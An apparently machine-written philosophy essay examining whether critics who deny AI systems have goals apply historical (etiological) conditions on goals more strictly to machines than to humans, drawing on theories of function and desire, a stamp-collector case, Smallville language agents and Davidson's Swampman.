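# Whether etiological conditions on goals are applied to AI more strictly than to humans

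## What an etiological condition is and when its use is a double standard

Some philosophers and critics of AI risk hold that a machine has no goals of its own, because neither natural selection nor the right kind of learning gave it any. Their opponents reply that natural selection did not give people most of their particular goals either, and ask whether the critics would also deny that people have those goals.

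The critics' demand is an etiological condition, which is a requirement that a state have a certain causal history to count as a goal, a desire or a representation. A goal is any outcome that a system's behaviour works to bring about. "Desire" is a narrower term for the mental state of wanting something, which together with beliefs explains what someone does.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a recent version of the critics' case. He argues that organisms have values because natural selection eliminated those that failed to survive, grow and reproduce, and the rest inherited a drive to do all three. AI systems went through no such process. They have "acquired preferences" that serve their users' goals, so Heylighen sees no reason to fear that they will want to dominate anyone. But he also grants, following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, that reinforcement learning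 (training by reward) is in essence a more efficient form of the trial and error that drives evolution. This makes his argument harder to pin down. If training is a kind of selection, then AI systems do have a history of selection, and the complaint must be that it favoured the wrong thing, namely usefulness to people. Heylighen also argues that an AI system does not produce and maintain its own parts as a living body does, but this concerns the system's present state, not its past.

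The reply's first premise is that human goals are only loosely related to evolution. People make up new goals all the time. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper on how agents choose what to pursue, treats this ability as a possible mark of human-like intelligence. It accepts that intelligence evolved but calls this "not very helpful" for working out the principles behind intelligent behaviour. If evolution explains so little about why a particular person wants a particular thing, a critic who demands an evolutionary history for a machine's goals needs to explain how the same demand applies to people.

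### Three notions of function

Etiological conditions on goals use ideas from an older debate in the philosophy of biology about what functions are. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Every working heart does both, but only pumping is its function.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. As Tugby puts it in *Teleology* (2024), the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there. Hearts also thump, but thumping is not their function because it doesn't explain why they are there. The definition also fits artefacts, since a chair is there because people can sit on it.

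Wright's definition has two well-known faults. First, a diseased heart that cannot pump does not produce pumping, so the definition seems to imply that pumping is not its function. Second, the definition counts some effects as functions when they are not. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current running through him prevents him from letting go, his grip persists because it conducts electricity, so the definition makes conducting electricity the grip's function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Wright conceded the point and later required that the effect be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means an adaptive effect.

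Karen Neander's 1991 definition instead specifies the process, natural selection. Roughly, the proper function of an organism's part is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led selection to favour the genes for the part. A heart has the function of pumping because ancestral hearts pumped, which helped their owners leave descendants and so spread the genes for hearts. This is called the selected-effects theory. Some versions count only recent selection, so on these a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. Others allow processes besides natural selection. David Papineau appeals to learning and Fred Dretske to conditioning, while Justin Garson argues that a thing can acquire a function by persisting because of what it does, even if it never copies itself. Philosophers have not agreed on which processes can give a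 thing a function, and much of the argument about machines depends on this.

Robert Cummins's 1975 causal-role theory leaves history out. It defines a part's function as what the part contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's pumping is a function because it helps to explain how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen around the body, and it would be one even if the heart had come into existence this morning. The weakness of the theory is that it counts too many effects as functions. Cummins himself noticed that the heart's activity also keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, which nobody thinks is the heart's function.

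Tugby, following Garson, suggests that the historical and causal-role accounts answer different questions, "why is it there?" and "what does it do?", and that biologists ask both. Sea turtles dig egg holes with their flippers, and digging seems to be a function of the flippers now, whether or not selection ever favoured them for it. A trained AI network likewise has many causal-role functions whatever its history, so a critic who wants to use the theory of functions to argue against AI having goals has to insist on a historical account.

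### Why the historical notion attracts philosophers

The main attraction of the selected-effects theory is that it makes sense of malfunction. A heart in cardiac arrest is still supposed to pump because, on this theory, its function depends on past hearts and not on its present condition. If a function were just something the heart can currently do, a heart that could not pump would lack the function, and nothing would have gone wrong with it. Some of Cummins's defenders reply that biology needs no natural notion of malfunction, and others treat malfunction as a departure from what is statistically normal. The selected-effects theory is nonetheless the dominant one in the philosophy of biology.

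Thoughts can also be mistaken. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If a mental state represented whatever caused it, this one would represent cats-or-crumpled-paper, and the person would have made no mistake. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories, what a mental state represents depends on functions, usually historical ones. Roughly, the state represents cats because the systems that produce or use it have a function that involves cats, and it still represents cats when paper occasionally triggers it. Desires raise a similar question, since something must determine what would satisfy them.

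Another advantage of selection is that it does not presuppose a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this a requirement: if functions are to explain how mental states come to be about anything, they cannot depend on someone's intentions, or the explanation is circular. A critic can therefore accept that a neural network has functions but object that, like a chair's, they depend on its designers' intentions. The objection has some force, because engineers choose what to train a network for. But the process that then shapes the network is mechanical, and people also shape each other deliberately, by teaching.

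### Content, desire and agency

A critic who asks for a history may want it to explain different things. One is a state's content, or what the state is about, such as whether a desire is for chocolate or for sleep. Teleosemantics is mainly a theory of content. A separate question is what makes something a representation at all, and a philosopher can appeal to history to answer one of these questions without doing so for the other.

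The demand may instead concern whether a state is a desire at all. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) associates teleofunctional theories with Elliott Sober and William Lycan. On these theories, mental states have functions, and part of the function of a desire is to combine with beliefs to move its owner to act. A state without that function would not be a desire, however much it resembled one.

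The critic may instead be asking about the whole system, as Butlin does in his own proposal. He argues that a system is an agent only if its behaviour comes from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and rewards. He points out that a heart has a function but pursues no goals, so functions in the parts do not make the whole an agent.

These demands are easy to confuse. A state with no content cannot be a desire for anything, so a machine that fails a historical test for content has no desires either. But a machine could have states with content and still not be an agent. Many theories of desire require no particular history, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that a wide range of them allow for desires in language agents, which are programs built around a language model that can plan and act.

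### Which history, and what it is for

A mechanism-level etiological condition requires the system that forms goals to have the right history, whereas a goal-level condition requires each particular goal to have its own history of selection. Humans meet the mechanism-level condition because natural selection shaped the brain. The goal-level condition is much harder for humans to meet. For example, a person who wants to complete a stamp collection probably has no ancestors who left more children because they wanted that.

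*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) presents teleosemantics as requiring only that the mechanisms that produce mental states have a suitable history and that those states are then used in the right way. A critic who relies on teleosemantics therefore needs a further argument to justify the goal-level condition. For example, a critic might object that nothing ever selected a chatbot's goal of booking a particular flight, then say of the passenger that evolution built her brain. Both statements may be true, but the critic has applied the goal-level condition to the chatbot and only the mechanism-level one to the passenger.

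The other distinction is between constitutive and evidential uses of history. On a constitutive use, the right history is part of what it is to have a goal, much as coming from the issuing bank is part of what it is to be a genuine banknote. A perfect copy is still a forgery, whatever tests it passes. On an evidential use, history is only a reason to believe or doubt that a goal is present. For example, a tutor who learns that a student saw the exam questions in advance has reason to doubt that the student understands the subject. But the student may still understand it, and a fresh exam would help to settle the matter.

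In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine evidential arguments against minds in language models. They count both a model's training and the mechanism by which it produces an output as part of its causal history. In some of these arguments, the critic claims that this history already explains the model's behaviour, so there is no need to mention desires. This succeeds only if the historical explanation competes with the mental one and is the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that critics usually establish either. Human behaviour can be explained in terms of neurons, and most people do not think this competes with an explanation in terms of wants. A critic must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human minds or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete only in the machine's case.

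Other arguments in their survey rule out the mental explanation outright, on the ground that behaviour is evidence of a mental state only when it has the right history. These come close to a constitutive use, because they depend on a claim about what a mental state requires. Grzankowski and colleagues think that the critic must prove such claims, and that the science of the mind is too young for the critic to do so.

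### Training by gradient descent

The history that machines do have is largely training by gradient descent. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Engineers usually start with random weights, feed in examples, and compute a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. *The New Associationism* (2026) explains that an algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for all the weights at once, how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Each weight w moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L, to w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this many times produces a trained network. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. Developers often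 follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a separate network trained on human judgements supplies the reward.

Whether this is the kind of selection that matters for functions is disputed. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes gradient descent as cumulative selection acting on the weights, but notes the objection that the variation is not random, since the gradient steers it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also describes a strong, highly directed form of selection that works on initially random weights. Butlin draws a looser analogy, in which training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others, so the effects help to explain why the surviving combinations are there. A critic can object that gradient descent revises a single network step by step, with no population of rivals competing to leave offspring.

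We can assess the charge of a double standard without settling whether training confers functions. If it does, trained networks have roughly the kind of history the critic asked for, and the critic must say what else is missing. If it does not, the reason may be that the variations in gradient descent are not blind, or that nothing in it reproduces. Much human learning seems open to the same objections. A child learning to talk does not try out sounds wholly at random, and her habits do not reproduce. A critic who rejects training for those reasons cannot then offer ordinary learning as the history behind human goals.

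### The parity test

A parity test takes a condition proposed for machines, applies it to humans whose goals nobody disputes, and checks whether they pass. If they do not, the critic is left with three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Goals require history C.
2. This person lacks C.
3. This person has the goal.

Any two of the three claims rule out the third. The critic needs the general requirement to argue against machines, so the first claim to reconsider is the one about the person.

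One response is to deny that the person has the goal. This is consistent, and some theorists accept such verdicts in imaginary cases. Butlin agrees that Swampman, a human duplicate without a history, would not immediately be an agent. The verdict is much harder to accept about a neighbour. It also removes most of the critic's reassurance about AI risk. If a person can plan for years, spend money and turn down other offers in pursuit of something without having a "goal" in the critic's sense, then a machine's lack of goals in that sense is not very reassuring.

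The critic can instead weaken C, either by accepting any selection process, including learning, or by requiring a history only for the mechanism that forms goals and not for each goal. Humans then meet the condition, but the critic has to apply the weaker version to machines too, and some trained networks may also meet it. A version that requires only that natural selection shaped the mechanism, for example, still admits every ordinary human and no present AI system. The critic then needs a reason for drawing the line at natural selection, beyond the fact that it gives the desired result.

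One can also leave C unchanged and show that the person meets it. Her goal may be a learned means to something evolution favoured, such as standing among her peers, or years of reward may have shaped the goal itself. These are factual claims about her, and they need evidence. If the standard is too loose, nearly any human goal can be traced to something ancestral, and the same standard would let a machine's goal meet C through its training.

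The critic's last option is to drop the requirement and treat C only as evidence. Other evidence can then support attributing the goal to a person who lacks C. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that we have more evidence about another human we meet face to face, who has a body like ours and acts as we do. It can therefore be fair to count the same gap in history much less heavily against a person than against a machine. But the critic can no longer conclude from history alone that the machine has no goals, since evidence about its behaviour or inner workings might outweigh the history.

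### When a difference in verdicts is unfair

A condition that humans pass and machines fail is not by itself a double standard. An eyesight test for drivers passes some people and fails others, and it is unfair only if the examiner waives it for friends or if eyesight has no bearing on driving. A critic of machine goals can likewise defend an uneven result by applying one stated condition equally strictly to both and explaining why the history it requires matters to having a goal. It is a double standard when the same critic holds machines to the condition but relaxes it for people without a reason that could also apply to machines. If one philosopher demands selection for every goal and another thinks human goals need no history, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent.

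There are similar complaints about other ways people judge AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf's term "anthropocentric bias" for, among other things, holding models to standards that humans would not meet either. It also mentions experiments in which the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the models get neither. An experimenter can correct that by giving both the same preparation. The nearest equivalent for a machine's and a person's pasts, which can't be made the same, is to describe both at the same level of detail.

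*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes a related charge, that people tend to accept an AI system's denial of inner states but dismiss an affirmation as a product of training, although training shaped both. The paper allows that each such habit might have a principled justification on its own, and critics who appeal to history deserve the same allowance. A successful charge against these critics would show that their condition, as stated, does not fit the human cases they accept. It would not show that any machine has goals, because the critics could repair the condition and a machine might still fail it.

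## A person who wants to complete a stamp collection

The parity test requires a person who indisputably has a goal that their ancestors never had, such as a stamp collector. Suppose a woman has spent eleven years trying to own every stamp in a certain series and lacks only four. She reads auction catalogues, writes to dealers and skips holidays to pay for the stamps she finds. The first postage stamps went on sale in 1840, so natural selection has had no time to favour people who wanted a full set.

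Suppose the collector wants the full set at least partly for its own sake, which makes her desire intrinsic. If she wanted the stamps only to sell them, her desire would be instrumental, and a critic could trace it back to something much older, such as a desire for security. Timothy Schroeder's *Desire* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar example, in which Ben intrinsically desires that the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, succeed. Schroeder thinks the innate structure of Ben's mind certainly cannot account for this desire. Psychological hedonists would deny that either desire is intrinsic, because they hold that people have only one intrinsic desire, an innate one for pleasure. But even on their view, the collector still desires the stamps as a means to pleasure.

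### Desire as a disposition to act

The simplest theories define a desire by what it leads a person to do. In the crudest version, a person desires something if she is disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This is too broad, because it implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Philosophers therefore usually include beliefs in the definition. On Robert Stalnaker's account, a person desires an outcome if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if her beliefs were true. Michael Smith defends a related theory, though he thinks desires are more complex than Stalnaker's account suggests.

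The collector easily meets Stalnaker's condition. If she believes that a dealer in Lisbon has one of the missing stamps, she will tend to write to the dealer, and if she learns that the stamp is a forgery, she will not bother. How she came to have these tendencies makes no difference. Smith thinks that a person can acquire a new intrinsic desire because believing that she would want something if she were rational tends to make her want it. But not every desire has to arise this way, and the process involves reasoning, not selection.

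Dennis Stampe raised a difficulty for these theories. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief itself disposes her to serve that way, even though she does not want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can handle the case because they define a desire by its function, which is to cause action. The player's belief does not have the function of causing the fault, even when it does cause it. They therefore had a reason unrelated to machines for bringing in functions, and with them history.

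### Pleasure, goodness and attention

On the simplest pleasure-based theory, a person desires that something be so if she tends to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. The collector enjoys filling a space in her album, and the four gaps annoy her, so she counts as wanting to complete it. Galen Strawson favours a theory of this kind partly because he can conceive of creatures that could feel pleasure but never act, and he thinks they would still have desires. Carolyn Morillo identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Neither account adds a condition about the creature's past. A machine may well fail a pleasure-based test, but it would fail because it lacks feelings, whatever its history.

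Some philosophers doubt that even human desires always meet such conditions. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, cites Dever's desire to run another 50-kilometre race, even though the thought of having run it gives him no pleasure. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, separates desires that involve feeling from goal states and thinks many philosophers confuse the two. If he is right, a pleasure-based theory could be true of desires that involve feeling but explain little about goals.

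Good-based theories identify desiring something with believing that it is good or, in Stampe's and Graham Oddie's versions, with its appearing good. The difference matters if the collector has come to think her hobby is a waste of money. She no longer believes that completing the set would be good, but it can still look good to her, as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. These theories have trouble with animals, because rats seem to want to get away from cats even though they may be unable to represent anything as good. This objection does not depend on the rats' ancestry.

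T. M. Scanlon holds that a person desires something in the "directed-attention" sense if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention keeps turning to apparent reasons for it. This happens to the collector whenever she passes a junk shop. Scanlon offers only a sufficient condition, and it best fits desires that are active at the moment. To include the collector when she is asleep, his account would have to count a disposition to have her attention drawn in this way, but it would still require no particular history.

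### Theories that take the whole package

Other philosophers decline to choose among these features. For a functionalist such as David Lewis, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the roles that common sense gives to desires, such as moving its owner to act, inclining her to pleasure and drawing her attention. Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, instead treat desires as states of the whole organism. Roughly, a person has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of her behaviour as rational. On both views, the collector wants to complete the set. Little else connects her letters, her reading and her missed holidays.

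Schroeder's list of commonplaces about desire, which a theory of this sort might draw on, includes "Creatures tend to desire what they need to survive and reproduce." The collector does not need stamps to do either, but the commonplace describes a tendency among creatures, and a state can count as a desire without fitting every item on the list.

Davidson, however, also held a historical theory of content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories points out. His theory concerned a person's own past dealings with the world rather than selection, and a woman who has handled stamps for eleven years has had many such dealings.

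In Schroeder's own theory, to desire something is to use a representation of it to drive learning by reward. The collector has the desire if filling a space in the album reinforces the habits that led her to fill it. Her past learning is evidence of how her brain uses the representation, but the theory defines desire by the use itself. Schroeder developed the theory from Fred Dretske's work on learning.

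### Papineau and the problem of novel desires

Papineau's theory requires a history of selection. He holds that a desire is for whatever effect it is "the desire's biological purpose to produce". Past selection must have favoured the desire, or more precisely the ability to form desires of that type, because it produced that effect. The theory works well for hunger. People who wanted food tended to get it, and they left more descendants than they otherwise would have.

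This theory works badly for new desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so when the desire first occurs it has no history of selection and therefore no content. More ordinary desires cause problems too. A desire for rain tomorrow cannot help to produce rain, and a desire to smoke does produce smoking but is unlikely to help anyone's descendants. If each desire needs its own history of evolutionary selection, the collector's desire doesn't meet that requirement either.

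Papineau can account for her goal in two ways. One is to count learning as selection. Garson and Papineau illustrate this in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* with a rat in a new environment, where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third that triggers feeding. The rat gets food when it approaches red things, so the first connection survives, but it gets nothing when it approaches blue things, so the second disappears. Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving connection has the function of causing feeding, and that on the usual version of teleosemantics its activity represents something edible. The rat did not need to have evolved a response to these particular objects. They support the example with evidence that unexpected rewards release dopamine, which may strengthen the connections that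 led to the reward.

Something similar may have happened to the collector as a child, if finding stamps brought her praise. But she has never completed the set, so completing it cannot have reinforced her desire to do so. At most, learning favoured a broader type of desire, such as wanting to fill gaps in a series. Papineau's phrase "that type of desire" allows for this, but he then needs to keep the type from becoming so broad that nearly any goal fits it.

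The other rescue builds the content of a new desire from its parts. The collector's concepts of a stamp, a set and ownership each have a history, or come from simpler concepts that do, and she combines them in a new way. Theories that start from concepts have no special difficulty with novel desires, but Papineau starts from whole beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why a desire to blow up a plane with a shoe explosive should be treated as built from parts when the belief that there is food in the fridge is not. Without an answer, this rescue looks ad hoc. It also gives up the condition on goals, since the history now belongs to the collector's concepts and her goal does not need one.

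### How an old mechanism gives a new desire its function

Millikan avoids the difficulty by starting from the mechanism that produces a mental state. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains Millikan's theory with the example of a chameleon, assuming that it changes colour for camouflage.

Selection favoured the chameleon's pigment system for producing whatever colour matched the background. Millikan calls this a relational proper function, because the system is supposed to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else. When the chameleon sits on a leaf, the system acquires the adapted proper function of producing that leaf's particular green. The green patch on the skin has the derived proper function of hiding the animal on that leaf, even if no chameleon has ever been that exact shade before.

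Roloff gives a general definition. Suppose that a mechanism produces an item. The item has the effect F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

1. The mechanism has F1 and F2 as proper functions.
2. The mechanism performs F2 by first performing F1.
3. The mechanism produced the item in roughly the way that such mechanisms performed F1 when they worked successfully in the past.

In the chameleon, F1 is producing a matching colour and F2 is hiding the animal. The second condition prevents an item from inheriting every function of whatever made it. For example, feathers keep a waterfowl warm and afloat, but they do not do one by doing the other.

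Honeybees show how an item can inherit several functions in a chain. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form depends on where the nectar is. The system that produces the dance has three functions: to produce a dance that corresponds to the location, to send other bees there, and thereby to bring in nectar. A particular dance inherits the second and third, so it may have the function of sending bees south-east even if selection never acted on that dance.

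Roloff applies the theory to concepts, beliefs and conditioned behaviour. The same steps can give the collector's desire a function:

1. Selection favoured a desire-forming system in her ancestors because it gave them desires suited to their circumstances, perhaps for things that had brought them rewards.
2. The collector inherited the system. As a child, she received praise for every stamp she found.
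3. In those circumstances, her system acquired the adapted function of producing a desire for stamps and, later, for the full set.
4. The system helped her ancestors by first producing desires and then, through them, getting people what they wanted. Her desire therefore has the derived function of getting her to complete the set.

Selection acted on the system in the first step but did not have to act on her desire because, as Roloff stresses, an item with a derived function needs no selection history of its own. Millikan's theory therefore requires such a history only of the mechanism, and the collector meets that condition even if she is the first person ever to want this set.

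She also need not succeed. According to *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014), a thing's proper functions can correspond to states of affairs that never come about. If the last copy of one of the stamps burned in 1923, her desire can still have the function of getting her to own it. The desire can also fulfill its immediate function but fail at a further one. The collector may fill her album but ruin herself, just as a bee's dance may send other bees to a field that someone has just mown.

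### Whether the extension is principled

Derived functions would be a poor defence if Millikan had invented them only to save cases like the collector's. Garson suspects something similar, complaining that Millikan first restricts functions to things that reproduce and then uses a second category to readmit things that do not. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru wants a single-clause analysis of function, and elsewhere objects that Millikan grounds direct functions in a history of selection but derived functions in the recent activity of a mechanism.

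Roloff replies that derived functions just redescribe relational ones. Saying that the pigment system has the function of producing green means that its function is to match the background and that the background is green. Both descriptions rest on the same history, and no extra theory is needed. This is a good answer to the charge that the extension is ad hoc, because biologists could not explain what selection favoured in the chameleon without mentioning the relation between skin and background, and that explanation is independent of the dispute about AI.

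The extension is less secure for desires because it is hard to say how they are supposed to relate to a person's circumstances. If the desire-forming system functions to produce desires for whatever has brought reward, the collector's desire is a normal product of it. If it functions to produce desires for things that help people survive and have children, her desire looks more like a mistake. Millikan's theory can cover mistakes because the third condition requires only an approximation to the historically normal process, "in some undefined degree". Roloff defends this leniency by arguing that malformed hearts are still hearts and false beliefs are still beliefs. That seems right, but with no limit on the degree, it is hard to name a human desire that the theory would exclude.

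Garson worries about the opposite problem, that derived functions are too limited. A bee can convey new information by changing the angle or speed of its dance, but it can never convey the idea of communism. Roloff answers that this limit is specific to bee dances. The mechanisms that form human concepts can respond to almost anything a person comes across, including democracy and microwave ovens.

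Garson and Papineau prefer to say that learning creates functions in its own right. They rely on Garson's rule, from *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, that something can gain a function by persisting, even if it doesn't reproduce. The rule needs limits, since hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones and nobody thinks that hardness is their function. Garson and Papineau answer that the rocks do not compete, because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's, whereas connections in the brain affect each other's survival. They concede that for familiar kinds of learning the two theories assign the same functions, because natural selection also shaped the learning mechanisms. The theories assign different functions only in unusual cases, such as when an addictive drug has hijacked learning.

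The dispute matters more for machines. Millikan's rule lets a network's goal-forming mechanisms pass functions on to new goals, as the collector's brain does, provided the mechanisms have functions themselves, whether from training or another source. If they have none, the machine fails a condition that the collector meets, and a critic who says so has applied the same condition to both.

### How many theories require a history

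The table gives the result for each theory, on the assumption that the collector wants the set for its own sake.

| Theory | What a desire requires | Does the collector pass? | History required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based (Stalnaker, Smith) | A disposition to do what one believes will bring the outcome about | Yes | None |
| Pleasure-based (Strawson, Morillo) | A disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure at how things seem | Yes, if stamps please her | None |
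| Good-based (Stampe, Oddie) | The outcome appears good | Yes | None |
| Attention-based (Scanlon) | Attention keeps turning to reasons for the outcome | Yes | None |
| Functionalist (Lewis) | An internal state that plays enough of desire's usual roles | Yes | None stated, though "normal" roles may bring one in |
| Interpretationist (Davidson, Dennett) | The desire helps to make rational sense of behaviour | Yes | None for desire as such; Davidson's theory of content adds a personal history |
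| Reward-learning (Schroeder) | A representation of the outcome drives learning by reward | Yes, if it does so in her | None beyond the capacity to learn in this way |
| Papineau, applied to whole desires | Selection favoured that type of desire for its effect | No, unless the type is broad or learning counts | Goal-level |
| Millikan | A mechanism with the right function produced the desire | Yes | Mechanism-level |

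Only the last two rows make selection part of what a desire is, so it is fair to say that most of the main theories of desire require no history of selection. Whether most philosophers accept those theories is a separate question, and the evidence here comes from specialists' judgements rather than a poll. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder calls the action-based theory "the most widely-held", and he has no stake in its popularity because he rejects it. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) names action, pleasure and reward-based learning as the three main answers that naturalistic philosophers have given, and selection is not among them. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) describes an account that defines desire by the job it does alongside belief and requires no particular feeling.

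They also allow history to matter through the theory of content. Many philosophers are representationalists, who hold that to desire something is to have an internal representation of it with the right causal powers. Eric Schwitzgebel estimates that probably most philosophers of mind hold a representationalist view of belief. Representationalism does not settle what makes the representation about stamps, and a representationalist can give a historical answer, as Millikan and Papineau do. So a philosopher can accept a theory of desire that doesn't mention history and still deny that a thing without a history could want stamps.

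### Language agents under the same theories

In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply many of these theories to language agents. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023 and populated with agents built on the language model GPT-3.5. Each agent had a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals. It recorded its observations as sentences, used the model to pick out the important ones and draw general conclusions, and then wrote a plan for the day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

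The best candidate for the agent's desire is the sentence in its memory that states the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this sentence counts as a desire on action-based theories because, together with the rest of the program, it disposes the agent to do what would make the party a success. Interpretationists should agree, since little besides the party connects all those conversations. The agents also consult their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserves attention, which partly satisfies Scanlon's theory. Lewis's functionalism fits almost by design, because the programmers gave the stored sentences the roles that beliefs and desires have in common-sense psychology. Some of these theories are so permissive that a simple reinforcement learning system may have desires too.

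Other theories are stricter. If desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, and the agents feel nothing, they have no desires. Psychofunctionalism, which defines a desire by its role in a scientific theory of human thought, may also exclude them because their internal organisation differs so much from ours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini question whether desire requires feeling. They can conceive of someone who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it, and they think we could know that visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. The strict theories distinguish the party planner from the collector by its feelings or its internal organisation, not by its lack of an evolutionary past.

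Cappelen and Dever are bolder. They think that language models act and have beliefs, which makes it a short step to desires. They are willing to conclude that the models have some form of pleasure if desire requires it. This will not persuade a critic who is more confident that the models feel nothing than that they want anything, because that critic can accept that desire requires pleasure and conclude that the models have no desires.

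Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also test the agents against Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism, which requires internal states that have content and causal powers and that behave roughly as common sense expects. They reason that the sentences in the agents' memories plainly have content because they are in English. But English sentences mean what they do because of the people who use them, and a teleosemanticist would ask what makes them meaningful for the agent. On Millikan's theory, the answer would depend on whether the language model, or the program around it, has functions of the right kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Millikan and Papineau when discussing desire but do not apply either philosopher's theory to the agents.

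### Whether the other theories take evolution for granted

A critic can object that leaving history out of a theory of desire proves little. Most of Schroeder's one-line definitions begin "For an organism to desire", and every organism that philosophers had in mind was a product of evolution. The philosophers may have left out a history of selection because they took it for granted. If so, the first seven rows of the table would show what distinguishes desires from other states in a creature that already has the right past, and they would not apply to a machine.

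This objection has some support, because functionalists often define a mental state by the role it "normally" plays. They do this because a severely depressed collector, for example, might still want the set and do nothing about it. Lewis used such a definition in 1980, partly to allow for such failures. Fodor's own theory of content likewise assumes an "intact" perceiver and thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these theories need some account of normal functioning, and if the best account is that a system works normally when it does what selection favoured it for, they depend on history after all.

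A functionalist can resist by explaining "normal" differently, for instance as what is statistically typical. The critic then needs an argument that only selection can explain what is normal. The usual argument, that a whole population can malfunction at once, is about functions in general. Some of the theorists also considered creatures very unlike ordinary organisms. Strawson thinks that a creature born without any capacity to act could have desires, and Schroeder accepts that a creature unable to move or feel could have them. But these creatures have unusual abilities, not unusual origins, so the examples show only that the theorists did not take every feature of ordinary animal life for granted.

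A shared background does not automatically belong in the definition of desire. All the people and animals that philosophers had in mind were also made of cells, and the critic would have to explain why the definition should include evolution but not cells. Millikan at least offers a reason, which is that functions explain how a mental state can go wrong. *In Defense of Proper Functions* presents her definition of function as a theoretical one, not an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by the word, so she can defend it by what it explains.

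Even if the critic is right that every theory in the table presupposes an evolved organism, only the organism and the systems that form its desires need to have evolved. The collector's desire for four missing stamps does not thereby gain a history of its own. A critic who accepts her desire because it comes from evolved systems cannot demand that each goal of a machine have its own history.

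## Swampman, a human duplicate without a history

The stamp collector can pass a historical test because natural selection shaped the systems in her brain that form desires. Swampman lacks even that evolutionary history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp as lightning struck a dead tree. His body broke down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turned into an exact physical replica of him. The replica left the swamp, moved into Davidson's house, and seemed to recognise his friends and write philosophy, and nobody could tell the difference.

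Davidson thought the replica could not recognise anyone, because it had never met anyone, and could not mean anything by the word "house", because it had never learned the word. He did not see how it could have any thoughts.

Suppose that lightning makes a duplicate of the collector instead. Her double writes to the dealer in Lisbon and frowns at the four gaps in the album. A strict historical theory implies that she does not want the stamps:

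1. A being has desires only if selection or learning produced them, or produced the mechanism that forms them.
2. Neither selection nor learning produced any part of the double.
3. Therefore, the double has no desires.

The collector's goal meets the etiological condition if the condition applies to the mechanism that forms desires rather than to each goal. Her double's goal still fails, because the double's desire-forming mechanism is as new as her desires. Yet the easiest way to predict the double's letters is to suppose she wants the stamps. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to theories that base mental content on past selection.

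### Accepting that Swampman wants nothing

Some philosophers accept that a duplicate formed by accident would have no beliefs, intentions or hopes. Millikan did so in 1984, before Davidson told his story, and she defends the view in *On Swampkinds* (1996). Her main concern is the duplicate's missing evolutionary past, whereas Davidson was worried about its missing personal past.

Davidson thought that Swampman could come to think once he had interacted enough with the world, but for Millikan a personal past is not enough, because how that past gives thoughts their objects depends on an evolutionary history. Butlin, who requires a history of learning or selection for agency, says only that Swampman would not be an agent immediately. On Garson and Papineau's view, too, learning could soon give functions to the double's brain, so she may lack desires only for a short while.

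Millikan argues that nothing determines what Swampman's brain is supposed to do. If it would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Swampman therefore cannot use his brain correctly or incorrectly. She concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think at all.

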